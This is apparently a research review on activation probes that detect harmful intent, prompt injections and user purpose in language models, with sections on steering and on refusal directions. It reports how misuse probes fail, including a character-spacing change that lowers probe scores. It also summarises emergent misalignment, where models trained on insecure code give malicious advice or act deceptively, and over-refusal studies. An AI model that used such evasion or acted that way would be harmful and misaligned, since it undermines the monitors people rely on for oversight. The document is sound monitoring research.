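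### Good ranking without a usable threshold

A probe can rank requests correctly within each topic and still block most legitimate requests at its threshold, as in the malware and cooking example. Invented scores for three pairs show why moving the threshold does not solve this.

| Topic | Score of harmful member | Score of legitimate member |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 9 | 8 |
| Forged cheques | 6 | 5 |
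| Lock-picking | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher than the legitimate one in every pair, but a filter has to apply one threshold to all requests. A threshold of 2.5 catches all three harmful requests but blocks two of the three legitimate ones. A threshold of 8.5 blocks no legitimate requests but catches only the ransomware attack. A threshold of 5.5 misses one harmful request and blocks one legitimate one. No threshold brings the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate below one third. If each harmful request is compared with every legitimate one, across all topics, the harmful request scores higher in 6 of the 9 comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.67.

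In this example, changing the topic moves the score by three points or more, while changing the requested action moves it by only one. The real scores seem to have a similar structure. Schwarz compared each harmful request with its true partner and then with a randomly chosen harmless request from the same category. On Llama, the harmful request scored higher in 83% of the comparisons with its true partner but only 71% of those with a random one. The second figure is barely higher than the 70% for comparisons across all categories. Sharing a broad category therefore made little difference, while sharing a specific topic and similar phrasing made a large one. The gap between true and random partners was smaller on the other models except Mistral 7B, and on Qwen 2.5 32B it could have been due to chance.

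A new threshold helps only partly when scores overlap. Schwarz chose thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, without changing the probes. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. He had set criteria beforehand for what he calls an "entanglement wall", which include strong evidence that this error exceeds 20%. Three of the five models met all the criteria. The two Qwen models gave mixed results because their margins of error were too wide.

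### Recovering the distinction with other training data

The probes that failed had been trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. Schwarz got much better results with three of the same models when he trained new classifiers on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the others. These classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995, and 0.930 to 0.982 when he applied them unchanged to the cohorts of 120 and 217 pairs. The activations evidently contain enough information to tell the harmful requests in these pairs from the legitimate ones. However, every category of request appeared in both the training and the test pairs, and he built all the cohorts by similar rules, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers would work on an unfamiliar subject.

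A stronger result in this respect comes from probes that he did not train on matched pairs at all. He assembled a separate reference collection of 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and used it to fit a direction that takes account of how activations vary within each class. The usual formula is

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average harmful and harmless activations and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much activations vary within each class and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which requests of the same class already differ a lot. Suppose the two averages differ by 1 on a topic axis and by 1 on an action axis. If the variance within each class is 4 on the topic axis and 0.25 on the action axis, the weights become 0.25 and 4. The probe now gives the action sixteen times as much weight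 as the topic, whereas a plain difference of averages would weight them equally.

This readout reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs and ranked every pair correctly. A related version, which estimates the covariance from the 125 nearest harmful and 125 nearest harmless reference requests, reached 0.943 to 0.964. The adjustment may have reduced the influence of topic, but this is unconfirmed because the reference collection, prompt formatting and method of combining tokens also differed from the main experiment.

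The thresholds again transferred less well than the rankings. On the reference data, they caught 95% of harmful requests and blocked 1 of 479 harmless ones. On the 70 pairs, they caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of legitimate ones. On the other cohorts, they blocked fewer legitimate requests, 5% to 14%, but caught only 56% to 91% of harmful ones. Schwarz chose these two readouts for the threshold test after seeing that they ranked the pairs well, so the readouts may do worse on new data.

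Studies of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse show a similar contrast, though they do not match prompts by topic. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), a probe trained on ordinary benign and malicious prompts classified these requests much as it classified malicious ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared wrongly refused requests directly with harmful ones, and a linear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.858 at its best layer.

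### How far words alone go

To test how much these results depend on activations, Schwarz repeated the experiments with classifiers that used only weighted counts of words or short character sequences. When trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, these text classifiers scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad set but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, little better than chance. Activation probes trained on the same data had scored 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. In this comparison, the activations provided information that transferred to the pairs and that the word and character counts lacked.

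The advantage largely disappeared when the text classifiers could learn from the pairs. Classifiers that counted words then reached an AUROC of 0.955, and those that counted character sequences reached 0.954. The activation classifiers trained on pairs scored a little higher, at 0.980 or more. But when Schwarz tested whether adding activations to a text classifier's output improved predictions, the three changes in AUROC ranged from −0.005 to −0.002, and all three margins of error included zero. With only 70 pairs, the test could have missed a small benefit, but it gives no evidence that the activations added anything to the text.

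This is partly because the pairs differ in the action requested. A request usually states that action in a verb, so a classifier can learn that "write" and "create" tend to appear in one kind of request and "review" and "classify" in the other. These words are legitimate evidence of the requested action, but they also make the pairs easy to classify without a language model. The drafting models and the reviewer may also have habitually phrased the two kinds of request differently.

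Schwarz also compared probe scores with the model's own choices. He showed Qwen 2.5 32B both members of 151 pairs, in both orders, and asked which request would be more harmful to fulfil. The model chose correctly 97.7% of the time, while the broadly trained probe ranked 87% of the pairs correctly. He then altered the requests by inserting a space between adjacent characters or an underscore after every letter. The model's accuracy stayed at 98%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and 0.721 with underscores. He also used the original harmful requests to set a threshold for the probe's scores. In pairs that the model judged correctly throughout, 37% of the harmful requests that the probe had originally flagged scored at or below the threshold with spaces, and 33% did with underscores.

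The probe may have failed because it used only the first 64 tokens of each request, and the inserted characters made every request longer than that. The model received the complete text when it made its choices, so the result does not establish that the probe depends on spelling while the model does not. Spacing out only some common function words, which lengthened the requests much less, left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.821.

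Researchers can also use matched pairs to test whether the model uses the distinction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took 42 pairs, copied parts of OLMo-3-7B's activations from one member of each pair to the other, and measured how much of the difference in refusal transferred. Copying the part along a single harm direction changed refusal about as much as copying a wider set of directions related to morality. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside that wider set. Some of the difference between the matched requests therefore affects behaviour. However, the experiment links this difference to harm and refusal, which are not the same as the user's purpose, and a related test on Llama gave a different pattern.

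### The requested action and the user's actual purpose

The two requests in each of the 450 pairs ask the model to do different things, but the sender's actual purpose is unobserved. Schwarz considered authorisation only when the request mentioned it.

A company's security team, for example, might ask for a fraudulent email to use in authorised staff training. A criminal might ask for a review of a fraudulent email to find and remove the signs of fraud. A probe that learned the labels perfectly would flag the first request but not the second. The near-perfect AUROCs are therefore evidence about requested actions on shared topics, and only indirect evidence about users' aims.

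### Prompt injections and their clean twins

Kale and Vishwanath apply the same method to prompt injections. They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an AI agent does tasks such as paying a bill while attackers plant instructions in the files and messages it reads. For each attack, they prepared other versions of the same moment. A clean twin comes from a run of the same task without the injection. A harmless look-alike keeps the attack's formatting, including a false signature from the user, but contains only a notice, for example that a meeting has moved to Friday. A third version asks a human reader to do something harmless, such as bring a laptop to a workshop.

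Standard probes are trained to separate moments just after an injection from other moments in attacked runs. Their median AUROC on this task was 0.99 across six models, in applications included in their training. The median fell to 0.87 against the clean twins. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions, so they were responding largely to position in the conversation, formatting and anything that resembled an instruction.

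Adding harmless counterparts to the training data reduced these false alarms, and each kind removed a different shortcut. With one type of classifier, adding clean twins cut the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding look-alikes cut the share of look-alikes flagged from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. With both, the figures were 16% and 9%. False alarms on harmless instructions also fell, from 85% to 26%, although no probe had trained on those. As with Schwarz's pairs, a word-counting classifier did about as well as the probe once both had the improved data, with an AUROC of 0.99 against the probe's 0.98 for separating attacks from clean twins. The probe was better at catching attacks written as plain text, and its threshold remained more useful in new applications.

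Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text in a tool's output that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. This differs from a user's harmful purpose, since the user may be honest and the inserted task may be harmless in itself. "Send £50 to this account" is an injection if a stranger planted it in a bill, but part of the job if the user asked for that payment. Detecting an injection depends on who gave the instruction and whether it departs from the user's request, while detecting misuse depends on what the user wants to achieve. The twins are also not matched in the way the 450 pairs are, because a clean twin lacks the inserted text and a look-alike usually concerns another subject.

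### Rules crossed with scenarios

A stricter design prevents any single part of the text from revealing the label. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) uses this design to test systems that check whether a described case breaks a written rule. It pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios. Suppose one rule requires a company to delete data within 90 days and the other requires it to keep data for at least a year. Deleting data after 30 days obeys the first rule and breaks the second, while deleting it after 400 days does the reverse.

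A classifier that adds one score for the rule to another for the scenario cannot classify all four cases correctly. The two violations together contain both rules and both scenarios, as do the two compliant cases, so the two pairs have the same total score. No threshold can put both violations above it and both compliant cases below it. A detector that classifies all four correctly has to evaluate the rule and the scenario jointly, or read activations in which the model has already combined them.

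Sadhu and colleagues tested several fast detectors, including probes on activations and separate models trained to detect violations. None reliably detected whether a scenario broke the given rule. Deleting the rule or replacing it with another left their accuracy unchanged, so they were responding to general signs of wrongdoing in the scenario. Only step-by-step reasoning overcame the problem. Most of the activation tests used a model with one billion parameters, which may not have combined the rule and scenario internally, so larger models could give different results.

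The design would suit research on user purpose because a user's role or authorisation, much like a rule, can make the same action acceptable in one setting and harmful in another. If the pairs combined each requested action with each stated circumstance, they would be much harder to classify from individual words than pairs that differ in their verbs.

### Chemistry and biology

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports tests on activations in two fields where legitimate experts and attackers share a vocabulary. A language model wrote queries for training the chemical weapons probes. For each of many combinations of a policy rule, a type of user and a situation, it wrote one request for prohibited information and one legitimate scientific query on a related topic.

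The results use a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. It is roughly the average detection rate over that range, and random scores would get about 2%. Every comparison used the same harmful chemistry requests and changed only the harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe scored 87.6% when the harmless requests came from random everyday conversations about other subjects and 68.0% when they were everyday chemistry questions. The corresponding figures were 86.8% and 69.9% on Qwen3 and 89.1% and 76.8% on Gemma 2. Harmless requests were thus considerably harder to distinguish from harmful ones when both were about chemistry, even for a probe whose training data included legitimate questions on related topics.

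These probes' scores depended on more than subject matter. They scored 98% or more when the harmless requests were science exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, probably because these look quite unlike requests for help with a weapon. A low false-positive rate on textbook chemistry is therefore weak evidence that a probe will treat a working chemist's requests as harmless.

In biology, the probes scored 94% to 96% at separating known attacks from ordinary conversations, but only 67% to 74% at separating biology conversations that violated policy from those that did not. Both the harmful and the harmless examples differed between the two tests, so the drop has more than one possible cause. The paper acknowledges that performance suffers in long professional discussions full of technical terms. Its new training method, which requires several passages to support a verdict instead of one alarming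 phrase, reduced this problem but did not remove it.

### Datasets that vary action, authorisation or motive

Several other datasets from 2025 and 2026 contain requests that activation studies could use, although their creators mostly tested how models respond. Most of these datasets vary something other than the purpose of the request.

For each of 430 software vulnerabilities, *CyberDualEval* (2026) requests an explanation of the flaw, a minimal demonstration that it can be triggered, and a working exploit. The three requests share a subject but differ in how directly usable the answer would be. They don't establish why someone wants it, since a defender may need an exploit to test a system. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts selected 150 requests, keeping only those whose category all three agreed on. These include 50 with a clearly legitimate purpose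 and 50 whose authorisation, target or setting was incomplete or whose subject had both good and bad uses. These groups concern purpose more directly, but the requests in them are not matched with each other. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes harmless security requests, labelled by experts, that resemble attacks.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) groups 542 expert-written biology prompts by how dangerous the requested knowledge is. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to examine activations on benign, dual-use and hazard-related prompts. The subject of these prompts differs from group to group. For example, one is about how undergraduate courses teach viral entry into cells, and another is about pathogens and public-health planning. A probe trained on either collection could learn how dangerous a subject is without learning anything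 about the person asking.

Uppaal and colleagues' triplets come closer to varying only the purpose. They had language models write benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task that were meant to be equally specific and complex, and they discarded sets whose intended purposes a model could not confirm. They used the 805 prompts to study models' answers, not their activations. The wording still changes with the purpose, so a classifier based on word counts would compete with a probe here, as it does on the 450 pairs.

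*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, keeps the query identical and changes only the motive behind it. One query is about how to make fire without matches. In the benign scenario, the person is preparing for a camping trip, and in the malicious one, they want to be able to destroy evidence of a crime. The query's wording can't distinguish the two motives, but a model that also receives the scenario has evidence of which one applies.

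## Experiments that change the purpose and keep the final message fixed

Requests for different actions usually contain different verbs, which helps explain why word counts did nearly as well as activations on Schwarz's pairs. An experimenter can avoid this problem by putting the evidence about purpose in an earlier sentence and ending both messages with the same words. Kwon did this for cases like the birdhouse, in which someone shares something they made and wants either recognition or an evaluation.

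### Two openings and one ending

Kwon wrote eight pairs of openings. In one pair, one sender is proud of something they don't usually share, and the other wants blunt criticism before publishing. Both then write, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Each of 60 objects appears once with each purpose, for 120 messages.

The probe reads the activation at the last position before the model starts its reply. The vector that enters the first layer at this position depends only on the token there, so it is the same for both purposes. Activations in later layers can differ only because attention has brought in information from the opening.

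The wording of the opening could still give the answer away, so Kwon trained the probe on seven of the eight pairs of openings and tested it on the remaining pair, repeating this until every pair had been tested. A baseline that counted the words in the whole message scored 0.48 on the unseen openings, about the same as guessing. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, the probe's accuracy was 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. With shuffled labels, accuracy at these layers never exceeded 0.61.

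Kwon also ran a version with openings deliberately worded to reveal the label. In that version, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer, including layer 6. The slower rise in the main experiment suggests that the model takes several layers to compute something that differently worded openings have in common.

### Harder versions of the test

The table compares the accuracy of the probe and the word-counting baseline on unseen openings in five versions of the experiment. Guessing would score 0.5.

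| Purposes compared | How the opening conveys them | Models | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise or evaluate | States a preference | 6 | 0.46–0.48 | 1.00 |
| Recognise or evaluate | Makes an explicit request in both cases | 4 | 0.69 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Recognise or evaluate | Implies it through circumstances | 6 | 0.65 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Vent or solve a problem | States a preference | 2 | 0.79 | 0.97–1.00 |
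| Receive support or help | Implies it through circumstances | 6 | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 |

In the original messages, senders who wanted an evaluation gave the model an instruction and senders who wanted recognition did not, so a probe could have scored perfectly just by detecting an instruction. To test this, Kwon rewrote the recognition openings as explicit requests too, such as asking the model to celebrate without giving notes. The probe still did far better than word counts.

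The implied purposes are closer to what a misuse monitor would have to detect, because few attackers state their aims. In these messages the sender never states a purpose, but mentions a circumstance, such as that the object is a birthday present for their mother or that it is going into their portfolio. The probe's accuracy fell only a little, but the baseline rose to 0.65, so the circumstances contained some words that hinted at the purpose.

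Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might have been detecting emotional tone. Kwon tested this by pairing each purpose with both warm and neutral settings. A probe trained only on warm messages cannot use warmth to tell the purposes apart. Its accuracy on neutral messages was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on neutral messages and tested on warm ones scored 0.75 to 0.80. Tone therefore cannot explain the whole result, although on the Llama model much of what the probe learned from warm messages did not carry over to neutral ones.

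The probe reached an accuracy of 1.00 on unseen objects in both of these models, but this test was easier than it sounds. The probe had seen all eight pairs of openings in training, and every object appeared equally often with each purpose, so the object gave no information about the label. All the objects were also human-made. The result is therefore weak evidence that a purpose signal would transfer from one subject, such as computer security, to another, such as chemistry.

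Kwon also applied the probe to 23 hand-written messages that did not follow the templates, including one from someone celebrating six months of sobriety. The probe classified all of them correctly.

The signal does not depend on training a model to be an assistant. Probes on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.99 accuracy. This fits Andreas's (2022) argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* that people write documents to achieve particular goals, so a model that predicts how a document continues benefits from inferring the writer's goal.

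### From encoding a purpose to acting on it

A model can encode what a sender wants and still reply as if they wanted something else. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback. By this measure, Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish only 65% of the time, although the probe classified every message correctly. Kwon scored the replies using a list of feedback phrases, and the scores agreed with the majority of three human raters on 88% of a sample of 60 replies.

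Kwon then tried to correct the behaviour by steering. At each step of the reply, the intervention replaced the activation x at the last position of one layer with

x′ = x + α · r · v

where v is a direction of length 1, r is the average length of an activation at that layer and α sets the strength. The difference between the two average activations at layer 24, where the probe peaked, did not work as v. The weights of a logistic-regression probe at layer 30 did. With these weights, the model honoured the wish 82% of the time at a strength of 0.5 and 98% at a strength of 1. At 1.5 its replies became incoherent. Kwon changed both the kind of direction and the layer, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

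| Model | Honoured by default | Honoured under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The gap between encoding and behaviour was clear in the first three models. The others already met most wishes for recognition, and steering produced no clear improvement. For most of the models, Kwon chose the steering layer using the same messages used to measure the effect, which can inflate the result. For two models, Kwon ran a fairer test, choosing the settings on half the objects and measuring the effect on the other half. Steering raised the figure from 70% to 100% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% on Llama-3.1-8B.

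Steering worked about as well as telling Qwen2.5-3B in a system prompt what the sender wanted, which gave 93%. A vaguer prompt, which told the model to consider what the sender was looking for, lowered the figure from 65% to 45%.

A large enough push in any direction might change a model's replies, so Kwon compared the learned direction with 48 random ones of the same length. For each direction, Kwon steered the model both ways on 24 messages and took the difference in how many replies offered feedback. The learned direction had the largest effect on both Qwen models, but only by one message, with 14 against 13 for the best random direction on Qwen2.5-3B and 16 against 15 on Qwen2.5-7B. With replies of up to 100 tokens, its effect on Qwen2.5-3B fell to 4, below the random maximum of 12, because the model went back to giving feedback. On Llama-3.1-8B, the learned direction tied with the best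 random one in short replies and led by 7 to 3 in longer ones.

Steering gave a null result for the choice between support and help, where the sender describes a difficulty and wants either to be heard or to have it solved. The learned direction produced differences of 6 on Qwen2.5-3B and 11 on Phi-3.5-mini, while random directions reached 19 and 16. The probe had detected this implied purpose on all six models, but the experiment gives no evidence that the direction controls behaviour. Most of the successful steering results involve purposes that the sender stated. The exception is the small set of hand-written messages that did not state the purpose. In that set, the model honoured 62% of wishes for recognition without steering and 100% with it.

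Kwon also applied the recognition direction to messages that explicitly asked for criticism. The share of replies that offered feedback fell from 77% to 7% on one of the smaller Qwen models, from 80% to 12% on the other, and from 68% to 42% on Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon interprets this as the added purpose overriding the sender's request. However, a direction that only suppressed feedback would have had the same effect, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. It does rule out strong steering as a practical remedy, because some users would lose criticism they had asked for.

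### Information carried forward from the opening

The identical ending shows that attention carried something forward from the opening, but this could be the sender's purpose or only the meaning of particular words. Testing on unseen openings rules out a probe that only memorised exact words. However, a language model gives words such as "flaws" and "weaknesses" similar vectors, so a probe could still recognise a new opening from near-synonyms of words in its training data. A classifier based on word or sentence embeddings, which also place similar meanings close together, would be a stronger baseline than word counts, which treat such words as unrelated. Kwon used sentence embeddings to check how replies were scored, but compared the probe only with word counts.

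This objection matters more when the purpose is implied than when the sender states a preference, because a stated preference makes the purpose part of the opening's meaning. When the purpose is implied, a probe that separates a birthday present from a portfolio piece could be detecting whether the setting is personal or professional.

The model may also not use the information at the end of the message when it writes its reply. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on the activation at the line break in rhyming couplets, and the probes could predict the rhyming word that the model would write at the end of the second line. They then replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of its attempts, but the replacement had almost no effect in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, which had up to 70 billion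 parameters. Those models still relied on the original rhyming word in the first line while writing the second. Ma and Rui point out that a probe can succeed at the line break because attention has gathered information there, whether or not the model uses it.

Kwon's models could likewise look back at the start of the message as they write, without using the signal that the probe detects at its end. Steering shows that adding a direction at the latest position can change the reply, but not that the unsteered model relies on what is already there. A more direct test would be to swap the final activations of two messages that differ only in purpose, as Ma and Rui did with rhymes.

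### Reading the user's purpose or the planned reply

Kwon's probe uses activations from the position just before the model's reply. These activations may differ depending on whether the model is about to congratulate or criticise someone, so a probe could separate the messages by detecting the coming reply.

Models encode some features of their replies before they start writing them. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks, called probes, on activations at the end of the prompt. The probes predicted, better than chance, how long the model's answer would be, which animal would appear in its story and whether its verdict on a factual statement would be correct. They also worked to some extent on datasets they had not been trained on. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports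 that, on 444 programming tasks, the activation at the last prompt token carried information about whether the model's first attempt would be correct, though this signal could partly reflect how hard the task is.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model a list of operations to program. They located 122 attention heads (separate units within the attention steps) that carried information about the next operation. They added the combined output of these heads to a second run of the same model and asked it what operation was under way. Three tokens before the code for an operation began, the model's answer matched that operation more than 90% of the time.

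They also tried the method on a chat model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. In one example, a user wrote that they'd had enough of their husband. Just before the model replied, the readout described advice to take drastic action, and the reply suggested confronting him with everything in one big argument. The readouts often, but not always, matched the tone of the reply that followed. They reflect what the model is about to do, which can differ from what the user wants.

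Kwon's results rule out the simplest form of this explanation. Suppose the probe read only whether the reply would offer feedback. On Qwen2.5-3B, 65% of the messages seeking recognition drew no feedback. Across the models, at most 80% of those seeking an evaluation drew some. The accuracy of such a probe would be at most

(0.65 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.73

but the actual accuracy was 1.00. The probe correctly classified even the messages that the model went on to answer in the wrong way.

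However, a planned reply also has other features, such as its tone. Kwon found that some replies to people seeking recognition were warm but still offered tips. A probe that detected the planned warmth of a reply could classify these messages correctly even though the replies contained unwanted feedback. The calculation is also less decisive for models whose replies usually matched the purpose, such as Phi-3.5-mini, which met 93% of the wishes for recognition.

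As a further check, Kwon fitted a direction that separated replies with feedback from replies without it, regardless of what the sender wanted. It was nearly perpendicular to the purpose direction, at about 83° to 85°. But a large angle does not prove that two directions carry different information. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions were about 73° apart, and each still separated the other's data well. Kwon also notes that the feedback direction was a noisy estimate.

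The results from base models only partly separate the user's purpose from the model's planned reply, because Dong and colleagues could predict features of the coming text from base models too. Another way to separate them would be to instruct the model to give the same short reply to every message. If the probe still worked, differences between planned replies could not explain its success. The same problem arises in research on misuse, because the planned reply to a harmful request is often a refusal.

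### How much eight pairs of openings can establish

The experiment is smaller than its sixty objects suggest, because the purpose depends entirely on the opening. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the choice of wording matters in research on whether models can tell that they are being tested. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and wrapped them all around the same tasks. For each of the 36 pairs, Noël computed a direction as the difference between the average activations under the two framings.

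The directions depended much more on the wording than on the tasks used to build them. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Two built from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. A single task was enough to recover nearly the same direction as the full set.

By the same reasoning, Kwon's experiment has closer to eight independent examples of each purpose than to 60. Kwon was right to test the probe on unseen openings, and its success there shows that the eight pairs have something in common. But one person wrote all eight pairs, along with the 23 messages meant to check that the result was not specific to the templates. Other people might express the same wishes quite differently. Kwon calculated the confidence intervals for behaviour by resampling the objects, so they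 do not include this source of uncertainty.

The largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-32B, had probe accuracies of 0.99 for stated purposes and 0.93 for implied ones. It honoured 78% of the stated wishes for recognition, and Kwon did not steer it. Much larger models might encode purpose more reliably, but the study did not test any. The senders also had no reason to hide what they wanted, unlike someone who plans to misuse an answer.

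### Insecure code for a stated educational purpose

Another experiment varied the purpose in a model's training data but kept the kind of answer the same. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code in response to requests that did not ask for it. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for example by giving malicious advice or acting deceptively, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not occur when the requests explained that the insecure code was for benign educational purposes, or when the models were trained on secure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

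The subject and the insecure code were similar in the two conditions, so the stated purpose seems to have changed what the models learned from the code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational version still produced insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data.

In the same tests, the educational models showed emergent misalignment a small fraction of the time when a system prompt said that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class. They showed none under the default prompt, and the original model showed none even with the cybersecurity prompt. Some of the broader bad behaviour had apparently been present in the educational models all along, tied to mentions of teaching. This complicates the idea that they had simply learned to treat insecure code as acceptable for teaching, because a model that had learned only that would not be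 expected to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

This behavioural comparison shows that a stated purpose can affect how training generalises, but it does not show how the activations encode that purpose, or whether they encode it separately from the words that express it.

### Inferred traits of users

Researchers have also examined activations for what a model infers about its user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied LLaMa2Chat-13B using conversations in which language models played users with assigned traits. They added the start of a sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activation at the end of the added text. The probes identified age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy.

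Steering along related directions changed the model's answers. It initially suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports directions for the same four traits in several openly available chat models. Neither study covers what the user is trying to achieve.

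A newer method covers many more attributes. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, trained a second copy of a model as a decoder. The decoder takes the first model's activations and a plain-language question, such as what nationality the first model has inferred for the user, and produces a written answer. The study built decoders for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

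Their training data resemble Kwon's messages in that an earlier text, here a system prompt, reveals something about the user, and the decoder receives only activations from the user's message that follows. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat.

Choi and colleagues distinguish a user's actual traits from the model's "revealed belief", meaning the traits its replies take for granted. If a model recommends a dress for a wedding, it has probably assumed that the user is a woman. On real conversations, the decoder for the smaller model matched users' actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. The distinction would also matter for purpose, because a model can reply as if a false claim about why someone wants information were true.

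None of the attributes that Choi and colleagues name is a goal. They include gender, age group, religion, marital status, employment and exercise habits. The decoder generalised to some attributes absent from its training, so a researcher could ask it what a user wants to achieve. But a correct answer would be hard to interpret, because the decoder is trained on beliefs inferred from the model's replies and might be detecting the planned reply instead of the user's purpose.

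## Steering experiments that separate judged harmfulness from refusal

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model does not use, as happened with the planned rhymes in Qwen3 and Llama-3. Steering tests more directly whether the model uses the information, but only if the output distinguishes between possible explanations, which a refusal often doesn't. A steered model may refuse because its activations now represent the request as harmful, or only because the added direction triggers the words of a refusal.

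### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues located the refusal direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Like a mean-difference probe, it comes from comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. If r is this direction with length 1, ablating it from an activation x gives

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Other researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness, and used it to detect harmful requests. The original comparison can't show whether it does, because chat models refuse most requests on the harmful list and answer most on the harmless list. The difference between the two averages could therefore reflect harmfulness, refusal or both.

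### Harm at one token and refusal at another

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish a model's judgment that a request is harmful from its refusal to answer, using chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Chat software wraps each message in a template, which adds a few tokens after the user's last word to mark where the model's turn begins. The researchers first found that without these tokens, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, even though they still received the whole instruction. The decision to refuse therefore seemed to form partly at the template tokens.

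"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" compares activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template text after the instruction. At each position, the paper identifies one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. It then examines harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused, since only in these cases does the model's response not match the harmfulness of the request.

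At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to other harmless ones. After the template, answered requests lay together and refused requests lay together, whether or not they were harmful. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the first position mainly encodes harmfulness and the second mainly encodes refusal.

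The clusters alone don't rule out the possibility that the model answers a harmful request because it has misclassified the request as harmless by the end of the template. Both positions would then encode harmfulness, and the second would be wrong more often. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the harmfulness pattern was consistent at only one of the neighbouring positions examined, the last token of the instruction, which grouped both kinds of misfit correctly in all the models.

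### The reply-inversion task

The researchers next computed a direction from each position. The harmfulness direction runs from the harmless average to the harmful average at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction comes from the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84°. As with Llorente-Saguer's two readouts, the angle does not by itself show whether the directions carry different information. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so steering did not separate them at first either.

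Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects. The prompt states what the user wants to do, such as make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model should answer "Certainly" if steering makes it judge the request harmful, but "No" if steering only pushes it to refuse.

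| Request | Answer without steering | Steered along the harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The result for the harmfulness direction is persuasive because the same direction produces a refusal when the model receives an ordinary request and "Certainly" when it receives the question about harm. A change in how the model classifies the request explains both responses, whereas a direction that only triggered refusals or only made the model more agreeable would explain just one of them.

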